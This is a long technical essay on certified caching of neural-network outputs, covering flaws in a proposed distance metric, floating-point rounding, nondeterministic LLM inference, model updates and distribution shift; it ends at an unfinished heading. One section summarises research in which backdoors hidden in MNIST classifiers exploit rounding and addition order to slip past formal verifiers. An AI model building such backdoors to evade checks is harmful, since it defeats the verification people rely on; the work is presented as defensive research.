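LAWS also needs a distance to decide which expert answers a query. It takes one from Magarshak (2026), in *Probabilistic Language Tries*, which defines

d(s, s′) = −log₂ P(s ∧ s′),

where s ∧ s′ is the longest opening that the two prompts share and P is the probability the model gives to that opening. The intention is that prompts with a long shared opening should be close together.

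The formula instead gives two prompts a larger distance when they share a longer opening, because a longer opening is less probable and so has a larger negative logarithm. Two prompts that share nothing have a distance of 0, because their only common opening is the empty one, which has probability 1 by Magarshak's convention.

Suppose a stored prompt has 20 tokens, each with a probability of one in ten, which is in line with Magarshak's figures for fluent English.

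| New query | Tokens shared | Distance from the stored prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated prompt | 0 | 0 |
| Same first half | 10 | 33.2 |
| Identical prompt | 20 | 66.4 |

With τ = 40, the cache would return the stored output for the unrelated prompt and run the model for the identical prompt. If several experts qualified, LAWS would use the one at the smallest distance, which would have the least in common with the query.

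The companion papers are inconsistent about this. In the paper on tries, Magarshak lists as a property that every prompt is at distance 0 from itself, then adds in brackets that this is true only of a prompt with probability 1. The same paper treats the stored sequence with the longest shared opening as the one at the smallest distance. In the compression paper, Magarshak acknowledges that a prompt's distance from itself is generally not zero, but still describes prompts at a small distance as sharing a long opening. Yet that paper's lookup procedure searches for the stored prompt at the largest distance.

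That lookup would find the longest shared opening, because it follows the query down the tree until no stored path continues. But the formula measures similarity, although it is called a distance. It also violates the inequality that both papers claim for it, which says that among any three prompts, no distance exceeds the larger of the other two. If two prompts share ten tokens and a third shares none with either, the formula gives a distance of 33.2 between the first two and 0 between each of them and the third.

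In LAWS, a prompt is some distance from itself, so Magarshak requires τ to be at least H to ensure that any sufficiently common prompt falls inside its own region. But no query can be farther from a stored prompt than that prompt is from itself, because no shared opening is longer than the whole prompt. A region that includes its own stored prompt therefore includes every query. The first expert built from a common prompt would answer everything, so the model would never run again.

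This is consistent with Theorem 3, which certifies each expert for every query. It would also make one of the paper's main results, Magarshak's proof that the hit rate never falls as the library grows, trivially true, because the hit rate would reach 100% with the first such expert and stay there.

The claim that LAWS includes ordinary prefix caching as a special case fails in the same way. The proof sets the radius to −log₂ P of the stored prefix. This is meant to match all prompts that begin with that prefix, but it matches all prompts. Elsewhere the paper sets the radius to zero, which would match only prompts that share nothing with the stored one, or share only an opening to which the model assigns probability 1.

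One better distance is P(s ∧ s′) itself for prompts that differ, and 0 for identical ones. It shrinks as the shared opening gets longer, and it satisfies the inequality. But the cache still couldn't use it to determine when an output is safe to reuse, because two prompts can share a thousand tokens and then end in "Reply in French" and "Reply in German". Theorem 1 doesn't involve the length or probability of the shared opening, and no other theorem connects τ, a ratio of output errors, to a distance in bits. Magarshak derives another value for τ by weighing the computation saved against the expected damage from errors. That calculation assumes a relation between distance and average error, so the resulting value looks reasonable but doesn't certify that an output is safe to reuse.

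### Magarshak's concessions

Magarshak names the size of Λ as the main limitation of LAWS and warns that it can grow exponentially with the number of layers, which may make validity radii very small. But by the paper's own formula, once 2ΛC exceeds δ, τ is negative and there is no validity region.

Magarshak proposes instead to measure an "effective" Lipschitz constant on ordinary prompts, and expects it to be much smaller. For production systems, the paper recommends calibrating τ on data. That may be sensible engineering, but the radius then comes from a sample of queries, so the guarantee can be no stronger than the sample supports. Relying on a sample also means giving up the claim that set LAWS apart from other caches.

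Magarshak conjectures that the effective constant grows at most polynomially with the entropy of the training text. One argument for this is that language models respond similarly to paraphrases, which would be impossible if they were extremely sensitive to every change in the prompt. But this only shows that some pairs of prompts have similar outputs, and a Lipschitz constant has to cover all pairs, including the questions about 97 and 91.

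Even a proof of the conjecture wouldn't guarantee that reuse is safe, because the effective constant is an average over prompts. If 99 prompts in 100 have a steepest slope of 1 and the other has a steepest slope of 1,000, the average is about 11. A radius based on 11 is about 90 times too large for the sensitive prompt, and the cache cannot identify which prompt that is.

In the paper's conclusion, Magarshak guesses more modestly that the effective constant is 10 to 100 times smaller than Λ. Taken literally, even a factor of 100 would only reduce 10¹⁶⁰ to 10¹⁵⁸. The gap would have to be far larger for the conjecture to hold.

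Magarshak also concedes that the results on library growth and shared learning assume a stationary workload, in which the mix of queries never changes. The argument that new experts become rare has a further gap. It lets the number of queries go to infinity, but Magarshak proves that the number of experts stays below roughly 2ᴴ only while the number of queries is below a fixed multiple of 2ᴴ. For a robot with H = 10, the limit is about 1,000 experts, which is plausible, but for 20-token prompts with 3.3 bits per token, it is about 10²⁰, more than any service could store.

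The LAWS paper contains no experiments. Magarshak doesn't compute Λ for any model or measure a hit rate on any workload. The advertised tenfold energy saving follows from an assumed 90% hit rate, and the paper leaves the difference between worst-case and typical sensitivity as an open empirical question. No corrected version or published reply seems to have appeared. In April 2026, a user called EGreg posted the compression paper on the forum Hacker News, where one commenter described it as "PURELY theoretical".

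### What a repaired version could claim

The most important repair is to certify each query separately. This means replacing C in Theorem 3, the largest possible difference between tokens, with r, the actual distance between the query and the stored input. A stored output is then valid whenever r ≤ δ/Λ, and an expert is valid whenever r ≤ (δ − e)/(2Λ). This is the ordinary Lipschitz rule for keeping an output within a tolerance, and it is sound for any δ if Λ is a correct bound. For a transformer with a Λ of 10¹⁶⁰, the rule allows reuse only for exact matches.

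It could do more for a small robot controller that reads a few continuous sensors. Suppose the controller has a Lipschitz bound of 2 and the tolerance is 0.05. A stored output is then valid within a distance of 0.025, but an expert with a fitting error of 0.01 is valid only within 0.01, because its bound still ignores how closely the expert follows the controller.

The expert would help only if a verifier bounded the difference between the expert and the network. If it could prove that this difference changes by at most 0.1 per unit of distance, the expert would be valid out to a distance of (0.05 − 0.01)/0.1 = 0.4, sixteen times as far as the stored output. Magarshak doesn't propose this. The affine functions that Joyce and Verschelde store for ReLU networks are the ideal case, because the difference is exactly zero inside their region.

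Parts of LAWS don't depend on the faulty proofs. If every region is sound, adding entries can never lower the hit rate on a fixed mix of queries, and robots running identical weights can share entries.

Using the model's own probabilities to decide what to store is also sound in principle. In the paper on tries, Magarshak proposes running the model on prompts to which it assigns high probability, before any user sends them. In one example, 1,000 stored prompts out of a million receive 52% of all requests, and after about 1,900 requests the cache has saved as much computation as it took to fill. This works with exact matching and needs no certificate. It does depend on users sending those prompts, and Magarshak's proof that such a cache beats one filled from observed requests assumes that each request is an independent draw from the model's own distribution.

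## Does the certificate describe the network that is running?

The certificates so far and the repaired rule for LAWS are all theorems about real numbers. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the network that answers queries computes a slightly different function from the one in the proof. The difference grows when an operator compresses or retrains the model.

### Rounding and the order of addition

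Floating-point arithmetic, the usual kind in neural networks, keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three decimal digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. Working from the left, it gets 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, and adding the other 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two fours first, the total is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. Unlike addition of real numbers, floating-point addition isn't associative, meaning that the grouping can change the sum.

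The differences are usually tiny. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes adding four numbers and their negatives in 10,000 random orders. This produced 102 different sums, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of zero, the correct answer.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, points out that rounding breaks the Lipschitz rule. A network running in floating point has no Lipschitz constant, because rounding can change its output by a fixed step however close two inputs are. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found false certificates from two verifiers. A Lipschitz bound usually overestimates the network's sensitivity, so it might leave enough margin to cover the rounding error.

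Murray tested this on the formally verified certifier by Tobler and colleagues. For each of three image classifiers running in float32 (about seven decimal digits), a search found 30 false certificates. Their radii were at most about 0.000002, far too small to matter to a cache. At the radii people normally use, it found no ordinary test image with a false certificate.

The result changed when Murray deliberately altered an MNIST network's weights to add a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancel the effect in the output layer. In real arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and the Lipschitz bound stays the same. In float32, adding the large numbers rounds away the last digits of the small ones, as adding 1,230 did with the fours. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray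 found another image within that radius that the running network labels differently. The same alteration to a CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of those issued.

Murray's repair subtracts the possible rounding error from the margin. In the notation used for the Lipschitz-margin certificate, a stored label with margin m is safe at distance r if

m − √2 · L · r − (E₁ + E₂) > 0.

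E₁ bounds how far rounding can shift the margin at the stored input, and E₂ bounds the shift at every input within distance r. (Murray replaces √2 · L with a tighter constant for each pair of labels.) The program computes both bounds layer by layer. Each layer can multiply the error it receives by about the layer's norm, and it adds new error in proportion to the size of the numbers it handles.

On MNIST, the share of certified images fell from 95.74% to 95.50%. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 46.12% to 18.90%, though measurements from a more precise run of the same network raised it to 32.95%. A classifier of handwritten characters with the same architecture lost only 1.16 percentage points. Murray attributes the difference to the inputs, because a CIFAR-10 photograph is a long vector relative to its certified radius, so its rounding errors are large relative to its margin. In float16, which keeps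 about three decimal digits, the method certified nothing.

A cache should also round up the distance it measures to a query and round down the certified radius. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* includes an attack that uses inputs whose distance, as common software computes it, is within the certified radius although the true distance may not be.

### Verifiers that miss the running network

As a defence, *Getting a-Round Guarantees* proposes rounded interval arithmetic, which rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. This makes the verifier's own calculation safe, but Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that the limits can still fail to contain the values the deployed network computes.

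Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if it correctly bounds the real-number network, and practically sound if it also bounds every result the deployment can produce. Their example uses 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, above which float32 cannot represent odd numbers. A verifier that calculates (1 + 1) + 2²⁴ never rounds, so its interval contains only 16,777,218. A computer that starts with 2²⁴ and adds 1 twice rounds back to 16,777,216 each time, which is outside the interval.

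One test of existing verifiers used backdoors hidden in an MNIST classifier with 98.11% accuracy. Each backdoor has a detector neuron that adds constants such as 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴, and the sum depends on the precision or the order of addition. When the sum takes a certain value, the network gives wrong labels and its accuracy drops to 0.11%.

They ran the three order-based networks in eight environments, one for each combination of software library (PyTorch or Flux), processor (CPU or GPU) and batch size (one image or ten). They also tested eight verifiers on the backdoored networks, in ten set-ups: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN in three set-ups, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. These cover interval arithmetic, linear relaxation and complete verification. A verifier passed if it certified none of the first 100 test images.

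| Backdoor | What activates it | Environments that activated it | Verifier set-ups that missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, as chosen | the chosen precision | 10 of 10 |
| Order1 | many orders of addition | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order2 | many orders, harder for verifiers to cover | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order3 | very few orders | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

In PyTorch on a GPU, the Order1 network had 0.11% accuracy on single images and 98.11% on batches of ten. Only the DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono set-ups detected Order2. Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck, because their proofs show that these methods don't guarantee such detection.

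Order3 never activated, so the failures on it are ones that could happen in some other environment. All four networks were sabotaged, and Murray's search suggests that ordinary float32 classifiers are much safer. A cache operator should worry most about weights from a source they don't trust.

Szász and colleagues recommend verifying the deployed network instead of an idealized version that uses real-number arithmetic, but they expect this to be feasible only with strong assumptions about the environment. If the order of operations is fixed, bound propagation can follow the same order with the same precision and rounding. They don't offer a verifier that does this, and they suspect finding the worst order is NP-hard. Murray's limit avoids that search because its rounding-error formula holds for any order of addition. It doesn't cover attention, smooth activation functions or GPU programs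 that fuse several operations into one.

Another approach is to avoid rounding. *Spec2Weights* (2026) presents twelve small networks whose certificates carry over exactly to float32, because the networks work with whole numbers below 2²⁴. A thirteenth, which computes dollar amounts from a person's income, is within $0.021 of the correct schedule in exact arithmetic and within $1.90 in float32 for every order of addition. Networks trained in the usual way don't have weights that let them avoid rounding.

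### When two fresh passes disagree

A cached output is supposed to match what a forward pass would give, but a language model can give different answers to the same prompt even when it always picks the highest-scoring token. Thinking Machines Lab sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times in this mode and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

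Servers process several users' requests together, and many of the GPU programs used for a forward pass, called kernels, divide up their sums differently for different batch sizes. The number of other people using the service can therefore change the last digits of a score, and occasionally the next token. These changes are commonly attributed to GPU cores finishing in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab found that this isn't the cause, because the usual kernels add in the same order whenever they receive the same batch.

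The most common of the 80 distinct answers appeared 78 times in 1,000, so no stored answer could match a fresh one word for word more than 7.8% of the time, even in a cache that requires an exact prompt match.

Prefix caching can also change the rounding. In one of Thinking Machines Lab's examples, a kernel adds up 128 tokens in four blocks of 32. If 80 of the tokens are already in the cache and the kernel handles them separately, it needs three blocks for those and two for the rest, so it groups the sum differently. Reusing keys and values is exact in real arithmetic, but it gives identical digits only if the kernel groups the tokens the same way with and without the cache.

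Kernels that add numbers in the same order at every batch size can be batch-invariant. With such kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, generation took 42 seconds with these kernels, instead of 26.

Later work has tried to reduce this slowdown. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single request for reproducible output cut a server's speed from 931 tokens per second to 415, because it forced the whole batch onto slower kernels. It also found that rounding rarely changes a token, but once it does, the rest of the answer usually diverges. Its system generates text with the fast kernels, recomputes it in windows of fixed size, and goes back to the last matching token if the two versions differ. More than half of the requests needed no correction. *CoRun* (2026) traces most of the slowdown to matrix multiplication and pads batches so that it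 can use the standard kernels there. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) accepts GPU kernels written by language models only if they are batch-invariant.

### What counts as the same output

A cache could promise identical bits, the same label or the same distribution of sampled text, and each promise needs different support.

Bit-identical outputs require an identical input, the same hardware and software, and batch-invariant kernels. A certificate with a positive radius can't guarantee bit-identical outputs across that radius, because the scores usually change slightly when the input does.

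Guaranteeing the same label is more practical. Szász and colleagues treat the output of a varying deployment as the set of all results it could produce, and they require every result to have the right label. Murray's rule achieves this for the networks it covers because it allows for rounding both in the pass that produced the cached label and in a fresh pass on the query. A similar rule for text would certify nothing for the Feynman prompt. Rounding alone changed the 103rd token, so the margin there was smaller than the rounding error.

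When a model picks tokens at random, a fixed seed repeats the random draws but doesn't stop the scores from varying with the batch. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) treats random sampling and score variation as separate problems with separate solutions. If a cache could prove that two prompts have the same distribution of answers, a stored answer would be a fair draw for either prompt. But every hit would return that same answer, so someone who asked for a story idea five times would get the same idea each time.

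For numerical outputs, a tolerance may be enough. *TAO* (2025) allows small differences at each operation when checking a computation. The limits on these differences combine proven rounding bounds with percentiles of measured errors, so they provide only a partial guarantee.

### A radius that survives new weights

Retraining changes the function much more than rounding does, but the same kind of argument applies. Suppose somebody proves that the new weights move each score by at most η throughout a stored region. The winning score may fall by η and a rival may rise by η, so the gap between them shrinks by at most 2η. The old bound L still limits how much the old model's gap can shrink between the stored input and the query. A stored label with margin m therefore stays valid within a radius of

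(m − 2η) / (√2 · L).

With m = 0.6 and L = 1, the radius is 0.424 before the update. It falls to 0.283 if η is 0.1 and to zero if η is 0.3. The limits for successive updates add up, so three updates with η = 0.1 also reduce the radius to zero.

The hard part is proving η for the whole region. Running both models on the stored input isn't enough, because they could agree there and differ a short distance away. If only the last layer has changed, η is at most the length of the change in a label's row of weights times the largest possible length of the layer's input vector, plus the size of any change in the bias. With an unchanged bias, a weight change of length 0.01 and a maximum input length of 10 give η ≤ 0.1. Changes in earlier layers pass through the later ones, which can make them many times larger.

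For a classifier with a Lipschitz certificate, running the new model on every stored input is usually simpler. With 10,000 entries and 10 milliseconds per pass, that takes 100 seconds and gives new labels and margins. The cache also needs a new Lipschitz bound L. Murray's program computes the layer norms for the CIFAR-10 network in 19.5 seconds, which is fast enough for frequent updates to networks of that size. The exact arithmetic that Tobler and colleagues used took tens of hours.

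Proving the bound η is more useful when the original certificates took a long time to compute. If a verifier has shown that the winning score leads by at least g throughout a region, the certificate still holds for the whole region when 2η < g.

### Pruned and quantized networks

Many updates only make a model smaller. Pruning removes weights that have little effect, and quantization stores numbers with fewer bits. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) treats the same network in real, float32 and low-bit arithmetic as three different functions, so a certificate for one doesn't automatically apply to the others. *Guaranteed Quantization Error Computation for Neural Network Model Compression* (2023) defines a guaranteed limit on the difference between a network and its quantized version over a set of inputs, which is the kind of limit needed for η.

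*Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) shows how to reuse randomized smoothing certificates after a network is modified. The method estimates ζ, an upper limit on how often the old and new networks disagree about noisy copies of an input. If the old network's leading label had a vote share of at least p, the same label's share in the new network is at least p − ζ, so the certified radius becomes σΦ⁻¹(p − ζ). For 8-bit quantization of a 110-layer CIFAR-10 network, ζ averaged 0.009. With σ = 1 and p = 0.9, that would reduce the radius from 1.28 to 1.23.

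The method was up to 4.1 times as fast as certifying the new network from scratch, because the probability of a very rare event takes fewer samples to estimate to a given precision. It still has to run the new network on many noisy copies of each input. With 1,000 copies per input, the number used to compute the average of 0.009, a cache with 10,000 entries would need ten million forward passes. The guarantee is also still statistical, and the chances of error in the old certificate and in the estimate of ζ add up.

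Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026) stress in *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* that two deployments with identical weight files can compute different functions if they store activations or the KV cache at different precisions. One of their certificates puts an upper bound on a quantized model's average loss on text from a given source. This bound can't guarantee that a particular cached output is safe to reuse, because a model with a low average loss can still make mistakes on individual inputs.

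Another of Eamaz and Soltanalian's certificates is closer to what caching requires. It identifies weights that an engineer can remove or flip in sign, in any permitted combination, without changing any prediction on a declared list of inputs. If the list contained every input in an exact-match cache, the stored predictions would still match those of the edited network. The guarantee doesn't extend to nearby inputs, though, and for new text they can only estimate from samples how likely the edits are to change a prediction.

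*Runtime-Certified Bounded-Error Quantized Attention* (Calver, 2026) describes a system that certifies part of the computation as it runs. The system keeps compressed keys and values on the GPU and the 16-bit originals in ordinary memory. At each step it computes a limit on the error in each attention head, and it can return to the originals when its checks fail. An 8-billion-weight Llama model has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so the system computes 1,024 separate limits for every token. Calver states that these limits together do not provide a guarantee for the whole model.

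### When to empty the cache

New weights invalidate every entry unless the operator has a proven η or runs the new model on the stored inputs. So do pruning and any change in precision, including that of the KV cache. No useful L or η is available for a large transformer, so the operator has to empty the cache, including stored keys and values. Otherwise, the new model would combine them with keys and values computed from different weights.

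A cache that guarantees identical bits must be cleared when the GPU or software library changes, because even batch-invariant kernels may give different digits on the new system. If a cache guarantees only labels, its entries remain valid as long as the certificate allows for rounding in any order and the new system still meets the certificate's assumptions about precision and kernels. If the certificate ignores rounding, the cache never had a guarantee for the running network, even on the old hardware.

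Each cache entry can carry a fingerprint of the weights, number formats, software and input processing that produced it. If the cache treats any mismatch as a miss, the operator doesn't have to delete old entries immediately when one of these changes. The model's name is not enough to detect such changes. Cloudflare's exact-match key, for example, identifies the model but not its weights, so if a provider replaced the weights under the same name, the cache would keep returning the old model's answers until they expired.

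## What does a certificate still guarantee when real inputs change?

A sound certificate for the running network covers every input in its ball, so it stays valid however the queries change. If a traffic camera's operator computes certificates in summer, those certificates also hold for any winter photograph that falls inside one of the certified balls.

Distribution shift, a change between the inputs a system was tested on and those it later receives, affects other figures quoted for a certified cache. The hit rate is an average over queries, and certified robust accuracy estimates a probability that Brau and colleagues define over random draws from a data distribution. Both can fall without any certificate failing. A sensitivity constant measured on sample inputs, such as the "effective" constant that Magarshak proposes for LAWS, may not hold for the new inputs, because the samples were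 the only evidence for it.

### Losing hits without losing fidelity

In the earlier example of a fixed camera with frames of 32 by 32 pixels, sensor noise alone puts two frames about 0.31 apart in L2 distance. The cached entry has a certified radius of 0.42. If the light changes every pixel value by one grey level, new frames are about 0.38 from the stored one, so they still produce hits. If it changes them by two levels, the distance is about 0.53, and the hit rate drops from nearly 100% to zero.

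Every miss goes to the network, so users still get the network's label, only more slowly. The first miss also creates an entry for the new lighting, and hits resume if that entry's radius is large enough. A cache with a fixed, untested threshold may instead keep its hit rate after the change while more of its hits return the wrong label, and nobody will notice unless someone runs the network on those inputs.

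A published certified score is a weak guide to how large the regions will be on new queries. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compares models that differ only in their random training seed on each of two tasks, classifying MNIST digits and identifying frost on Mars. On MNIST, the seeds that did well on one test set also tended to do well on another, but for the Mars models this correlation was weak. The variation between seeds was also larger than many of the improvements that papers on certified robustness report. To predict a hit rate, an operator therefore has to measure it on the service's own recent queries.

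### What a clean calibration run proves

Without a usable certificate, an operator can still test a reuse rule by running the network on a random sample of the queries that the cache would answer and counting how often the cached label differs from the network's. If the true mismatch rate is p, the chance of finding no mismatches in n independent queries is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. If 3,000 queries produce no mismatches, the operator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. To support a limit of one in a million, the operator would need three million queries with no mismatches.

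The operator has to choose the rule before the test. Someone who tries 20 thresholds on the same sample and keeps the loosest one with no violations must allow for 20 chances of passing by luck, which doubles the limit to about 6/n.

If a shift makes no input more than w times as likely as before, the violation rate can grow by at most a factor of w, so the limit becomes 3w/n. Suppose 30 of the 3,000 test photographs were taken at night, and half of all later queries are night photographs. Night photographs are then 50 times as likely as before, and the limit rises from 0.1% to 5%. Considering the night photographs alone gives about the same limit, because 30 tests without a violation support a limit of 10% for night queries, which are now half the traffic.

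If the sample contained no night photographs, w is infinite and the test puts no limit on errors at night. Even a finite w is hard to know, because it depends on queries that haven't arrived yet. Some caches use conformal and online methods of error control, which handle sampling more carefully but also need assumptions about later queries.

The same reasoning applies to a measured sensitivity constant. Suppose an operator takes 999 pairs of a query and a stored input, and records the largest change in output per unit of distance. If the next pair comes from the same source, the chance that it exceeds the record is at most 1 in 1,000. This bound does not limit how far the pair might exceed the record, and it no longer applies after a shift, because the new pair then comes from a different source.

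An experiment with a related measurement shows that little may carry over from one kind of input change to another. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tests whether a prediction's stability under sample perturbations helps detect errors. On corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, a consistency score detected errors less well (0.737) than the network's own confidence (0.815). Combining the two improved detection on noisy images by 0.13 when the researchers fitted the combination on labelled examples of the same corruption, but by only 0.002, which wasn't statistically significant, when they fitted it on all the other families of corruption.

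### Why random noise rarely changes the label

A serious argument for accepting queries well outside the certified ball is that a certificate has to cover the worst possible direction, and ordinary noise almost never points that way.

Suppose the boundary between two labels is flat and lies at distance R from the stored input, in a space of d dimensions. Only movement straight towards the boundary matters. If random noise has length ℓ, its component in that direction is roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of ℓ/√d. For noise of length R√d/3, that standard deviation is R/3. The noise crosses the boundary only if the component exceeds R, which is three standard deviations above average and happens about 0.1% of the time.

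For a CIFAR-10 photograph, d is 3,072. If R equals a certified radius of 36/255, or 0.141, the noise can have a length of 2.6, about 18 times the radius. Noise of that length typically changes each colour value by 12 grey levels, which is clearly visible as grain.

Real boundaries aren't flat, but Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that the relation between error rate under noise and distance to the nearest error also holds for gently curved boundaries. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested this relation on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused 1% errors and searched for the nearest misclassified image. Most results were close to the flat-boundary prediction. For a CIFAR-10 network that makes 1% errors under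 noise of length 5.54, that prediction puts the nearest misclassified image only 0.23 from the test image.

The relation is too loose for a noise test to prove a radius. In one photograph of a panda, noise produced the label "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. From that rate, the flat model predicts the label at a distance of 0.246. One attack found it at 0.189, and another found a different wrong label, "indri", at 0.024.

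### Why this does not justify larger regions

A cache that accepted every query within 2.6 would rely on the difference being noise, but the distance doesn't determine whether it is. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with a photograph of a goldfinch. A random change with an L2 length of 19 is imperceptible, while another change of the same length replaces the bird with a pineapple.

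Changes in lighting, viewpoint and compression alter many pixels in a coordinated way. An extreme case is a classifier that labels CIFAR-10 photographs as light or dark by adding up all their pixel values. If a photograph is 0.141 from the boundary, random noise of 12 grey levels changes its label only about 0.1% of the time, but shifting every pixel by 0.65 of a grey level towards the other label is enough to change it. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) obtains the factor of √d for linear classifiers on the condition that their weights point in a random direction. Training adjusts the weights to separate real photographs, so there is no reason to expect their direction to be random relative to light and shape.

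Even a little freedom to choose the change reduces the safe distance. Fawzi and colleagues considered the worst change within a random m-dimensional subspace, which means adding any combination of m random patterns to the image. The distance to a different label is then about R√(d/m). If m is 1% of d, this distance is about 10R, compared with about 55R for a single random direction in a CIFAR-10 photograph.

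An attacker who can choose any direction can change labels just beyond the certified radius. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports a CIFAR-10 network with 81.6% accuracy and 70.6% certified robust accuracy at a radius of 36/255. An attack that could change each colour value by up to eight grey levels reduced its accuracy to 21.0%. Most everyday changes are less harmful than an attack but more harmful than noise of the same length, and these results don't show where a given change falls between the two.

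### Certified networks in fog and snow

Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021) ran the best-known experiment on certificates under distribution shift, reported in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*. They used randomized smoothing instead of certificates computed from weights. They measured the average certified radius on images with 15 kinds of corruption, each at five strengths, counting the radius as zero whenever the predicted label was wrong.

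The researchers grouped the corruptions by spatial frequency. High-frequency corruptions, such as noise, vary from pixel to pixel, while low-frequency ones, such as fog, vary smoothly across the picture. The table gives the results for networks trained with Gaussian noise, the standard method.

| Test images | Average radius, CIFAR-10 | Average radius, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.461 | 0.600 |
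| High frequency: noise, pixelation, JPEG compression | 0.435 | 0.385 |
| Middle: blur, elastic distortion | 0.353 | 0.228 |
| Low frequency: brightness, contrast, fog, frost, snow | 0.301 | 0.155 |
| All corruptions | 0.363 | 0.256 |

Low-frequency corruptions reduced the average radius by 35% on CIFAR-10 and 74% on ImageNet. To test whether the drop was specific to these corruptions, Sun and colleagues also added single-frequency patterns to CIFAR-10 photographs, each with an L2 length of 4. The average radius stayed high under high-frequency patterns but was always below 0.3 under middle- and low-frequency ones. Changes of equal length can therefore affect a network very differently.

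Training can recover part of the loss. Randomly altering the frequencies of the training images and penalising inconsistent predictions raised the average under all corruptions to 0.460 on CIFAR-10 and 0.397 on ImageNet. The average for low-frequency corruptions on ImageNet was still only 0.239.

Certificates can still be useful to a cache after such drops, although Sun and colleagues conclude that the drops make the guarantees useless. Each radius still holds for the smoothed classifier at its stated confidence, but an entry created in fog covers fewer later queries. The averages fall both because radii shrink and because mistakes become more frequent. They count a wrong label as zero, so they don't show how large a region the cache would give to a stored mistake.

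The experiment also doesn't measure how often a corrupted version of a photograph falls inside the clean photograph's ball. This is probably rare, because changing every pixel by just three grey levels moves a CIFAR-10 photograph by 0.65, which is more than the average radius.

Later work on certificates computed from weights has looked mainly at accuracy under shift. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) compared methods of training networks to be easier to certify by bound propagation, and concluded that such training could improve performance on unfamiliar data. Better accuracy would make the stored labels more useful, but it wouldn't by itself enlarge their certified regions.

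Checking for hits at an inner layer may not solve the problem either. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) tracked the features of an ordinary image classifier, ResNet18, across layers under corruptions such as noise and fog. The share of features that remained stable fell in the deeper layers. Fischer and colleagues' templates can match different people's handwriting, but these results suggest they may not match foggy and clear photographs of the same object unless the network is trained to ignore fog.

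### Guarantees for a described shift

If an operator can describe the expected change precisely, a verifier can check the network's outputs under that change. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents a method that uses a generative model trained to imitate a real-world shift. The verifier treats the generator and the classifier as one network and checks the label for every image the generator can produce within a range of settings. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) included a benchmark of this kind, in which the generator slants handwritten digits.

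The method works only on classifiers smaller than the popular ones, and the proof is less relevant the less realistic the generator's images are. A cache would also have the same problem as with certified rotations, because a real photograph will nearly always differ slightly from any image the generator can produce.

Other guarantees limit how much the average loss can rise when the input distribution shifts. They measure the shift by its Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the old inputs would have to move to match the new distribution. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) shows that if this distance is at most ρ, the average loss rises by at most ρ times a Lipschitz bound for the loss and the network combined.

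With a combined bound of 1 and a loss between 0 and 1, a uniform brightness change of one grey level could raise the average loss on CIFAR-10 photographs by at most 0.22. For photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, the limit is 1.52, which guarantees nothing because the loss can't exceed 1. The theorem also assumes that the correct label for each input stays the same. Gokavarapu and colleagues point out that unlabelled data from the new conditions can't show whether it does.

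*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) avoids using the network's Lipschitz constant by randomly altering each input before classifying it. For colour shifts, the method multiplies the red, green and blue values by random factors whose base-2 logarithms have standard deviation σ. If the average shift has size ε on the same logarithmic scale, accuracy falls by at most erf(ε/(2√2 σ)), where erf is a standard function related to the normal distribution. With σ = 0.8, making every photograph's red values 15% stronger relative to green and blue gives ε = 0.2, so accuracy can fall by at most 10 percentage points.

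Kumar and colleagues state that their guarantee covers overall accuracy, not the stability of any particular prediction, so it can't justify reusing a particular cached output. An average shift of 0.2 could also mean that nine photographs in ten stay the same and the tenth shifts by 2.

One of their variants keeps only one randomly chosen colour channel and has a certified accuracy of 87.1% for colour shifts of any size. This suggests a more useful approach for a cache, such as always keeping the green channel and dividing it by its highest value. All colour-shifted versions of a photograph would then become the same input, apart from rounding, and an exact-match cache would recognise them without any certified radius. The service would have to accept the network's accuracy on these single-channel images, and fog or a moved camera would still cause a miss.

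### Correct proofs of wrong answers

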